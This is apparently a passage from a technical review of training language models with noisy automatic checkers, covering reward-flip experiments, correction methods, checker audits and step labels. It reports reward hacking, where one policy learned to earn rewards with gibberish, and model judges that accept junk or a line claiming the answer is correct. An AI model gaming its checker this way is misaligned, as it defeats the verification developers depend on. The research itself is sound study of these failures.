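Several teams have flipped rewards at random to see how much noise a policy can tolerate, and their results differ greatly. In the table, MATH and MATH-500 contain competition problems, GSM8K grade-school mathematics, and MBPP basic Python exercises. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, and Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped the rewards for all answers to a question together. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, flipped the reward for each answer separately.

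| Team | Model | Test | J | Score without errors | Score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | MBPP | 0.4 | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | MATH | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% |

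The first row is a run in which 40% of questions had reversed rewards. Its figures come from a survey by Gupta and Joshi, who also report that another model in the same project, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards.

The severity of the noise explains some of the spread. The worst loss in the table, 30.7 points, came from a checker with false-positive and false-negative rates of 40% and 50%, which is barely better than guessing. But the two rows above it have identical error rates, and one model lost 0.2 points while the other lost 27. Each result appears to come from a single run, so a difference of a point or two means little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

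The experiments differ in whether errors affect whole groups or single answers. Reversing every reward in a group exactly reverses the advantages. If two of eight answers are right, the advantages of the right answers change from +1.73 to −1.73, and those of the wrong answers from −0.58 to +0.58. When this happens to 40% of groups, correct updates still outnumber reversed ones by three to two, so the policy moves in the right direction at a fifth of the speed. A group whose answers are all wrong is still harmless, because after the reversal they all pass and their rewards remain equal.

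Errors made separately on each answer do more damage to such groups. If the checker misjudges each answer with a 10% chance, 57% of groups of eight wrong answers will contain at least one false pass, and training on those groups will push the policy toward wrong answers. Plesner and colleagues compared the two patterns at a 10% error rate, measuring the average share of unit tests passed, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers. The best score was 90.0% with no errors, 89.1% when the errors reversed whole groups, 86.4% when they reversed single answers, and 85.4% when they flipped individual test results. The 86.4% and 85.4% figures are averages of only two runs.

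A real checker is unlikely to reverse every verdict on a question. A wrong answer key, for instance, usually rejects the right answers without accepting all the wrong ones, so most groups get no passes and no training signal. Plesner and colleagues calculated the effect of false positives and false negatives that each affect whole groups independently. With rates of 10% and 30%, 63% of groups would keep the correct advantages, 3% would get reversed ones, and 34% would get none. Reversing every verdict in 20% of groups gives the same J of 0.6, but the other 80% keep the correct advantages. The average policy update is the same in both cases, but updates vary much more in the second.

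The title *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also overstates what the experiment shows. Plesner and colleagues tested on only 90 problems. With 20% of groups reversed, the average loss was less than a point, but the 95% confidence interval included a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. They also added no errors to the penalty for failing to put the answer in a code block. The untrained model scored only 48.7%, and many of its early answers were cut off, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to finish and format them.

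The training set-up explains some of the larger losses. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed ten passes through the data, so policies that learned more slowly ended with lower performance. They also used a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far from its starting model. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens only the reward, so the balance point is closer to the starting model, and training for longer doesn't recover the loss. Rad and colleagues derive the same effect. Their prediction that noise only delays learning applies to training without the penalty, as in their own experiments.

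El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. In a short follow-up with Llama-3.2-1B, adding a standard form of clipping raised accuracy under noise by 5.7 to 6.8 points. They didn't report the effect of clipping without noise, so some of this gain may also occur when the labels are clean.

More computing power doesn't necessarily make up for a poor checker. In the grade-school mathematics experiments from *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, generating more answers per question still left a gap between noisy and clean training, and each increase helped less than the one before. These experiments don't directly test the theory of Rad and colleagues, which is about training for longer.

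None of these conditions explains why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a J of 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning. The model clearly matters in ways that the error rates don't capture, so one model withstanding a noise level is weak evidence that another will.

Some of the most pessimistic findings concern errors that aren't random. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that a model scored 8.5 to 10.0% lower when trained on incorrect reference answers than on correct ones. Gupta and Joshi explain that these answers came from the model's own mistakes, so the errors favoured what it already tended to get wrong.

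### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the checker errs, there are two main ways to adjust the training. A backward correction changes the rewards so that, on average, they equal the true ones:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With false positives at 10% and false negatives at 30%, the corrected reward is 1.5 for a pass and −0.17 for a fail. A right answer passes 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time and averages 0. Dividing by J also makes the rewards more variable, because it magnifies the random errors. When J is 0.1, the gap between the rewards for a pass and a fail grows from 1 to 10.

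The backward correction needs both error rates, and it has no effect when applied directly to the rewards in GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction's shift and change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore used it mostly with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, they divided by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

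They tried the correction with reward models that other developers had trained to grade mathematics. To measure the error rates, they set aside 20% of the problems and corrupted half of the correct answers, for example by changing the numbers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. With its scores as rewards, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%, and that of Qwen3-0.6B from 70.9% to 73.2%. On programming problems, where the reward model was much worse and passed 53% of bad programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

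The correction can't identify which labels are wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all questions, so with Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty. A developer might get much of the same benefit by weakening the penalty, and the published comparisons don't separate the two effects. The error rates may also be inaccurate, since a policy's own mistakes can be harder to spot than an answer with a number changed.

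In one test with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% when trained with the correction, compared with 65.7% when trained on perfect rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise, but a lucky run could also explain the result.

A forward correction reweights the verdicts in the update using only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 30%, a pass counts for +0.3 and a fail for −0.7. A right answer passes 70% of the time, so its average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A wrong answer's average is negative as long as J is positive, meaning that wrong answers pass less often than right ones. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it is −0.6. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable, which makes right answers more probable because the probabilities must sum to one. The false-positive rate doesn't need to be known,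 because while J is positive it affects only how fast the model learns.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested both corrections and found that the forward correction learned faster and was more stable under heavy noise. The error rate it needs is also easier to estimate, because a developer can have a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected during training. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough. In an experiment where the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the errors that real checkers make, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

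Both methods assume that all correct answers are equally likely to be mislabeled, and that the same is true of all incorrect answers. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, where the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

### When random rewards raise scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is unexpected because a reward decided by a coin toss has a J of zero, so a policy should learn nothing from it.

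Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. Researchers have proposed three explanations for these results.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much an update can raise a word's probability. If the limit is a fifth of the current value, a word with a 5% chance can rise only to 6%, while a word with a 90% chance has a ceiling of 108%, so the limit never affects it. Random updates that would otherwise cancel out can then favour whatever the model already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through problems by writing code and tends to get those problems right, so writing code more often would raise its score. Models without a similarly useful tendency would gain nothing.

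Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems that the model can't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for this model, but it doesn't explain how random rewards lead the model to produce memorised answers.

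Other researchers have argued that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards. The experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the question is still open, and more than one explanation could be right.

Zhu and Kang obtained almost the opposite result with the same model. Training it with random reference answers made it 6.7 to 27.8% less accurate than before training. Hardly any of the model's answers will match a random reference answer, and those that do are almost always wrong, so this differs from rewarding answers by coin toss. Zhu and Kang also rewarded the model for putting its final answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right. This worked at least as well as training on incorrect answers, so some of the improvement in experiments like these may come from learning to present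 answers in the form the test expects.

Higher scores after training on a new set of labels therefore don't show that the labels are right. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, so at most 7.7 points can be attributed to the labels being correct. To detect this problem, a team could compare a new checker with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, or test several families of models on problems written after the models were released.

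The same doubt applies to the tolerance results, since Lv and colleagues also trained a Qwen model and tested it on MATH-500. Its score rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the labels reversed on 40% of questions, and the low starting score suggests that some of the early gains came from how the model presented its answers. But when they reversed the labels on half of the questions, which brings J to zero, the model didn't learn. In that experiment, at least, the improvement depended on the labels being right more often than wrong.

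## Systematic errors in automatic checkers

Real checkers make mostly systematic errors, which cluster where each checker's method is weak.

A rule that compares answers with a key tends to reject right answers written in an unexpected way, because it passes only what it can match. A test suite tends to accept programs with bugs that nobody thought to test for. A language model acting as a judge has no fixed rule and often accepts wrong answers that look right. All three tendencies have exceptions, most of which depend on who wrote the checker and for what purpose.

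### Answer-matching rules

A rule-based checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its formatting and compares it with the answer key. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested this process by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rewrite the checker rejects is therefore a false negative, and no one needs to judge it.

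Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them used the same software library with different settings and disagreed on half of the cases. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections under the library's default settings. A policy that tends to end its answers with a full stop could therefore lose reward repeatedly, even though the full stop doesn't change the answer. However, real models don't produce all of these rewrites equally often, so the percentages don't show how many real answers each checker would reject.

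One of the four checkers also produced false positives in a regular pattern. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by about 0.01% or less, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the right answer was smaller. This pattern isn't visible in the checker's overall false-positive rate on off-by-one answers, which was 16%.

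In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on model-written answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers, and 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one of the checkers accepted 47% of the right answers. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder questions, whose answers tend to take a more complicated form.

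In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong and asked two language models to grade them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers to be correct. When the researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand, they disagreed with the models on only one.

This 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false-negative rate. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the checker rejects 14% of the right answers (its false-negative rate) and all of the wrong ones. It would reject 112 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections would be mistakes.

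The most common cause was ordinary language in either the answer or the key. One question asks whether a stopped clock or a clock that runs a minute slow shows the correct time more often. The key gives the answer as a full sentence, and the checker rejected "stopped". Other rejections came from formatting or notation, such as writing k < −5 instead of the interval (−∞, −5). A few categories are more debatable. Xu and colleagues accept 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which a strict examiner might not.

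### Test suites

MBPP, the set of basic Python exercises, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on the original tests and examined all 2,821 cases in which it earned a reward for a program that failed the extended tests. About 48% of these programs were verifiably wrong, and the figures for two other models were 45% and 63%. The original tests do reward some buggy programs, but failing a stricter suite doesn't prove that a program has a bug, since the stricter suite can be wrong too.

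Larger projects have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan in which an attacker tried to get a patch (a code change) known to be wrong past the tests. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep revising. These figures measure how many test suites can be beaten deliberately, not how often a wrong patch written in good faith passes by accident.

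The same audit found an exception. Of the new tests a language model wrote to close the gaps, 61.9% were defective and rejected the project's own reference fix. Tests written to catch wrong programs can easily reject correct ones too.

Language models can, however, write good checkers for some tasks. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples. One of the researchers independently judged 177 outputs from the models being trained, and agreed with the programs on 99 of the 101 they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected. It probably helps that a program can calculate whether a counterexample meets the stated conditions. There is no comparable calculation for checking whether a code change fixes a reported bug.

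### Model judges

Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, a language model used as a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. The judge had higher rates of both errors, but the larger gap was in accepting wrong answers.

Some judges accept responses that aren't answers. Huang and colleagues took 471 questions and replaced the answers with junk, such as empty symbols (a single opening bracket, for example), gibberish, or a statement to the judge that the answer was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, accepted 29.7% of the empty symbols. The larger general model Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4%, but larger models weren't reliably better, since the mathematics model of the same size accepted 18.9%.

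The design of the judge seems to matter more. Most judges in the experiment wrote out some reasoning before giving a verdict. xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, accepted almost none of the junk. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer written reasoning, so a judge that writes none is harder to fool. But xVerify was also trained specifically to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the reasoning. Other judges with specialised training accepted a lot of junk, so training alone isn't enough.

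A strong judge with an answer key can be very accurate on ordinary answers. GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with two human annotators on 1,000 of them, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.93. Some judges are too strict rather than too lenient, like AceMath-7B-RM, which rejected far more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. A developer therefore can't assume which error a judge will make more often, and needs to measure both error rates on the kind of answers the judge will grade.

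### An audit of SWE-Gym

Tests for software tasks taken from real projects can both reject correct fixes and accept incorrect ones. SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks that Pan and colleagues built, includes a task if the original code fails the tests and the project's own fix passes them. This shows that the tests can be passed, but not that they classify other fixes correctly.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked the tests in two ways. To find false negatives, they worked through the individual assertions, which are the separate checks inside each test:

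1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every assertion that a fix has to satisfy, along with the issue and the relevant code. They flagged any that might reject a correct fix.
2. For each flagged assertion, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the project's fix in the detail under suspicion.
3. The agent ran the tests. A task counted as having a false negative only if a flagged assertion rejected the alternative, and the model that wrote the alternative considered it a reasonable reading of the issue.

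When the models disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's fix and they debated the case. This happened for 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

Of the 2,001 tasks that the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected some correct fix. About half of these tasks required behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. Others depended on an exact piece of text, an arbitrary design choice, or the name of a function that the issue never mentioned. The tests came from the pull request that resolved each issue, so their authors already knew what the fix looked like and had no reason to allow for a different one.

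To find false positives, the researchers used patches that had passed the tests. Two models labelled each patch without access to the tests or the project's fix. A model that labelled a patch as wrong had to supply a counterexample, a short script that gives the same output on the original code and the project's fix but a different output on the patch. This proves that the patch changed behaviour that the project's fix preserved. In one task from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, a patch passed every test but ignored an option that users can set.

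A patch counted as wrong only if both models labelled it incorrect and a counterexample worked. By this standard, 484 of 1,854 distinct passing patches (26.1%) were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the models didn't agree that another 37.3% were correct, and the method can't detect a patch that breaks nothing but only half fixes the problem.

Execution proves that the tests reject a particular alternative, but whether the issue allows that alternative is a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed that the issue and the code left the matter open for 33 of 45 flagged assertions. Of 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher said the same of only one and the other of only three. Of 15 supposed false positives, one judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12. The models flagged somewhat too many problems, but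 the researchers confirmed most of their findings.

### Unsolved tasks are often mislabelled

The audit also compared the errors with how hard each task appeared to be. Qwen3.5-9B, the model the researchers planned to train, attempted each task eight times before any training. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it solved between one and seven times.

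The models that audited the assertions hadn't seen these success rates. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only verdicts that both models confirmed (68% against 13%) and when they used labels human annotators had made for a different project (61% against 21%).

Repairing some of the tasks gave further evidence. Claude added the missing requirement to the issue without giving away the solution. The model's average number of successes out of eight then rose by 2.1, but it did not change on unrepaired tasks that the researchers measured again. One repair added the exact error message that the test required, and the model's successes rose from zero to seven. Some of these gains may have come from the added requirements hinting at where the fix belonged. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts passed all the checks.

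OpenAI found the same pattern in evaluation benchmarks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three bugs.

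OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, were found to be flawed, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't review. Three experts had checked each of the 500 tasks in 2024 to remove these problems, so human screening had missed many of them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and human engineers found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so by that estimate they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

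Some of those passes are probably false positives, because the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Others may come from memorization. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software.

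As models improve, they solve more of the tasks with sound tests, so flawed tasks make up a growing share of the unsolved ones. A developer who assumes that every unsolved task is hard will therefore be wrong more often over time.

### A task that rewards wording

One flawed SWE-Gym task shows what these errors do in training. The task is based on a request to the pandas maintainers to discourage users from passing raw JSON text to the function "read_json". The usual way to do this is to show a warning, but the request doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test requires the exact text from the original project, including the instruction "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object".

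In one group of eight attempts at this task during training, the policy added a warning every time. Two attempts reproduced the required sentence and passed. Four failed only the test that checks the wording, and the other two failed that test and something else.

The researchers trained with Dr. GRPO, so each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. When two of eight attempts pass, those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. The four good fixes with different wording are therefore penalised as much as the two attempts that failed elsewhere.

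The policy can't work out the required message from the issue or the code. It can guess, or it may have seen the pandas source code before. Training on this task could therefore reward recall of the project's text, much as memory helped GPT-5.2 with "edit_only". The test is sensible for pandas maintainers because it catches accidental changes to the message, but it is a bad label for grading a programmer who has never seen that message.

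This task came up six times in the two runs with detailed records. Eight attempts passed, and 15 failed only the wording test. When the researchers stopped requiring the exact message, 11 of those 15 passed.

### Why dropping unsolved tasks isn't enough

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, because these use computing power and rarely produce any reward. Even if most of these tasks are also mislabelled, dropping them is a poor substitute for an audit. They do little harm, because a group in which every attempt fails has no effect on the policy.

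The table shows the sample of 512 original tasks. Over three training runs, 2,365 groups contained both passes and failures and so affected the policy.

| | Never solved before training | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 77 | 435 |
| Tasks whose tests reject correct fixes | 57 | 85 |
| Groups from those flawed tasks that affected the policy | 21 | 461 |

Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the groups through which flawed tasks affected training. The pandas task would stay, because the model had solved it in two of eight attempts before training. Filters based on reward variation have the same problem, since the wording test produces plenty of variation.

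A flawed task doesn't always mislead the policy. Zhang and colleagues could disable every suspect assertion and rerun the tests on 20 of the flawed tasks that were sometimes solved. In 26 of the 49 groups that had affected the policy, at least one failed attempt now passed. If the other tasks are similar, about half of the 461 groups included a penalised fix that deserved to pass.

The filter also discards hard tasks that have sound tests and that a policy may start to solve later. In a training set of audited tasks, tasks the model had never solved beforehand supplied 6.9% of the groups that affected training.

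### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better labels produce a better policy by training Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The first set contained original tasks, and the second was the same set with its 77 never-solved tasks replaced. The third contained only tasks that had survived the audit, and the fourth was the third with new tests added to catch false positives. The table shows the average percentage of tasks the trained models solved on two benchmarks, plus or minus one standard deviation across runs.

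| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 (638 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 |
| Original, never-solved replaced | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original tasks. The two sets had the same number of tasks and nearly the same starting success rate (49.8% and 48.3%), so neither size nor difficulty explains much of the gap. On SWE-bench Pro, training on the original tasks brought no improvement.

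Each set had only three runs. Averaged over both benchmarks, all three runs on audited tasks gained more than any run on original tasks. If the two sets were equally good, this would still happen by chance one time in 20.

The result for the filter is less certain because it depends on a single bad run. The filter's average gain across the two benchmarks was 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the unfiltered tasks, but the filter's would have been 2.3 points without that run. The experiment gives no good evidence that the filter helps, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

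The experiment also does not show why the audited tasks worked better. They had fewer groups with misleading rewards, but also more hard tasks that a policy could eventually solve. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description, so most of the benefit probably came from replacing bad tasks, and repair is still largely untested as a training method.

The comparison covers one model, one source of tasks and 80 training steps. The benchmarks also have label errors, which the researchers assume affect every training set equally. But a policy that had learned to guess unstated details might score higher on a benchmark that rewards the same guesses, and the true advantage of audited tasks would then be larger than measured.

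An audit like this costs at least $1.30 per task, not counting the GPT agents' work. A cheaper version might find most of the flaws. Claude's first reading of the assertions, with no alternative fixes or test runs, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched it on 95%. No one has yet trained a model on tasks chosen this way.

### Adding stronger tests

The fourth training set was meant to deal with false positives. The researchers turned their counterexamples into 493 new tests covering 143 of the 512 tasks. Compared with the audited tasks alone, scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs.

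With the new tests, the average reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower. Nearly all of the drop came from stricter grading, because the reward fell by about as much when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from the earlier runs. The new policy had barely learned to avoid the bugs, since it passed the added tests only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the old one would have in the two runs that the researchers compared.

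One reason may be that the new tests caught only about a quarter of the false positives. The benchmarks are also poor at detecting an improvement, because their own tests accept wrong patches, so a policy that wrote fewer wrong patches might not score higher. Zhang and colleagues also mention another project, Arctic-SWE, which reported gains from strengthening the tests on 4,889 tasks with weak ones, but with only one run per condition.

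Zhang's MBPP experiment compared training on the original tests with training on the extended ones, using the same problems and computing power. It avoids the flaw in the benchmarks by grading new problems with the extended tests, and its analysis plan was public before the results existed. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the model trained on the extended tests was only 0.20 points better, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.75 points.

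The false positives in that experiment may have done little harm because they had little in common. In the largest group, all 55 wrong programs were different, so a policy had no single pattern to learn. The share of rewards that went to such programs also didn't grow during training. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps. A stronger policy, or one trained for longer, could still find a pattern to exploit, and false positives that share a pattern can make training collapse.

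### Sending rejected answers to a second checker

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so one way to improve them is to have a language model recheck only the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to do this. Using TinyV added 6% to the training time and raised average scores on four mathematics tests by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

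Most of that gain came from one of the four tests, which the researchers built from questions with hard-to-check answers. Scores on it rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points, while gains on the other three tests averaged only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The rule-based checker graded those three, so it may have missed some improvement in answers it couldn't recognise. Even so, TinyV seems to help mainly with questions where the first checker was failing.

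A second checker used this way can only turn rejections into passes. It removes false negatives, but it adds a false positive whenever it passes a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

Even a low false-positive rate could matter when a policy is still weak. Suppose the policy gets 200 of 1,000 questions right, and the rules reject 28 of the right answers and all 800 wrong ones. If the second checker accepts 25 of those 28 but also 5% of the wrong answers, it adds 40 false positives, and about 17% of all accepted answers are now wrong. The Youden index would still rise from 0.86 to about 0.94, so adding the second checker would help if its errors were random. But if the 40 wrong answers have something in common, the policy can learn to produce more like them.

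Huang and colleagues do report the mistakes of their second checker, a small general-purpose model. On answers like those in its training data, about 30% of those it accepted after the rules had rejected them were wrong. It also accepted only half of the right answers that the rules had rejected. Adding it still raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%, though training took 25.7% longer.

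They then trained the second checker to be more accurate. It rescued more right answers, and a slightly larger share of its rescues were correct across the four datasets. But the policy trained with it scored only 55.6% at best and later learned to get rewards for single symbols and gibberish. With xVerify as the second checker, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout training. A developer choosing a second checker therefore needs to know both how accurate it is on ordinary answers and how it responds to nonsense.

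## Judging a reasoning step by whether the final answer comes out right

Answer checks and test suites grade finished work, but a quality detector that scores each step of an argument needs a label for each step. A step such as "let x be the number of boxes" has no reference answer to check it against.

Outcome supervision means training on final results, and process supervision means training on a judgement of each step. Much of the interest in process supervision dates from 2023, when Lightman and colleagues succeeded with human labels for each step. Most other teams could not afford labels on that scale, so they looked for ways to compute step labels from final answers.

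### Rollout labels

Wang, Li and colleagues introduced the most widely used method in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and they measure it by experiment:

1. A model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer, and a program splits the solution into steps.
2. For each step, a model called the solver receives the problem and the solution up to that point. It completes the solution several times, with enough randomness that the completions differ.
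3. A checker compares the final answer of each completion with the answer key.

If c of k completions reach the right answer, the soft label for the step is c/k. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to read the steps, but the method uses a lot of computing power. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 completions.

If the checker never makes a mistake and this solver has probability q of reaching the right answer from this point, the soft label equals q on average, and the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>. The step's correctness affects either label only through q, which also depends on the solver's skill and the difficulty of the problem.

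Two examples, each with eight completions, show how this method can mislabel steps. In the first, a solution contains the line "12 × 15 = 170", and the solver corrects the result to 180 in three completions. The step gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375, although it is wrong. In the second, the step is right, but the problem is so hard that the solver succeeds from there only 10% of the time. There is about a 43% chance (0.9<sup>8</sup>) that all eight completions fail, which would give the step a hard label of 0. Its soft label averages 0.1, well below the 0.375 for the wrong multiplication.

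Sampling more completions reduces only one of these errors. With 64 completions, the right step would almost certainly get a hard label of 1, but so would a wrong step that the solver recovers from 10% of the time. *Math-Shepherd* compared its hard labels with human labels for 160 steps and found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

A stronger solver has the same two effects, because it can reach the right answer from more of the correct steps and more of the wrong ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven solvers with human labels from PRM800K and found agreement of 61% to 67%. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels slightly less often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

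If the outcome is defined as the solver's chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, the random variation from sampling only eight completions is label noise, and sampling more completions reduces it. The difference between that chance and the correctness of the step is proxy mismatch, which remains however many completions are sampled.

### Rollouts, a model judge and human labels

To test how much this matters for a detector, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained detectors on four sets of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Two sets covered the same 860,000 examples. For one, the team made hard labels from eight completions per step. For the other, a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each solution and judged its steps directly. The other two sets were the public *Math-Shepherd* labels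 and the human labels in PRM800K.

The team used two tests. In best-of-8, a model writes eight solutions to a problem and the detector picks one, which counts as a success if its final answer is right. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that people have checked step by step. The detector has to find the first wrong step, or report that there isn't one. Its score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

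F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b its accuracy on sound ones. A detector that approves everything therefore scores 0.

The last column of the table shows how often the detector caught the flawed step in ProcessBench solutions that still reached the right answer.

| Labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | Flaws caught behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
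| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 26.2% |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 38.2% |

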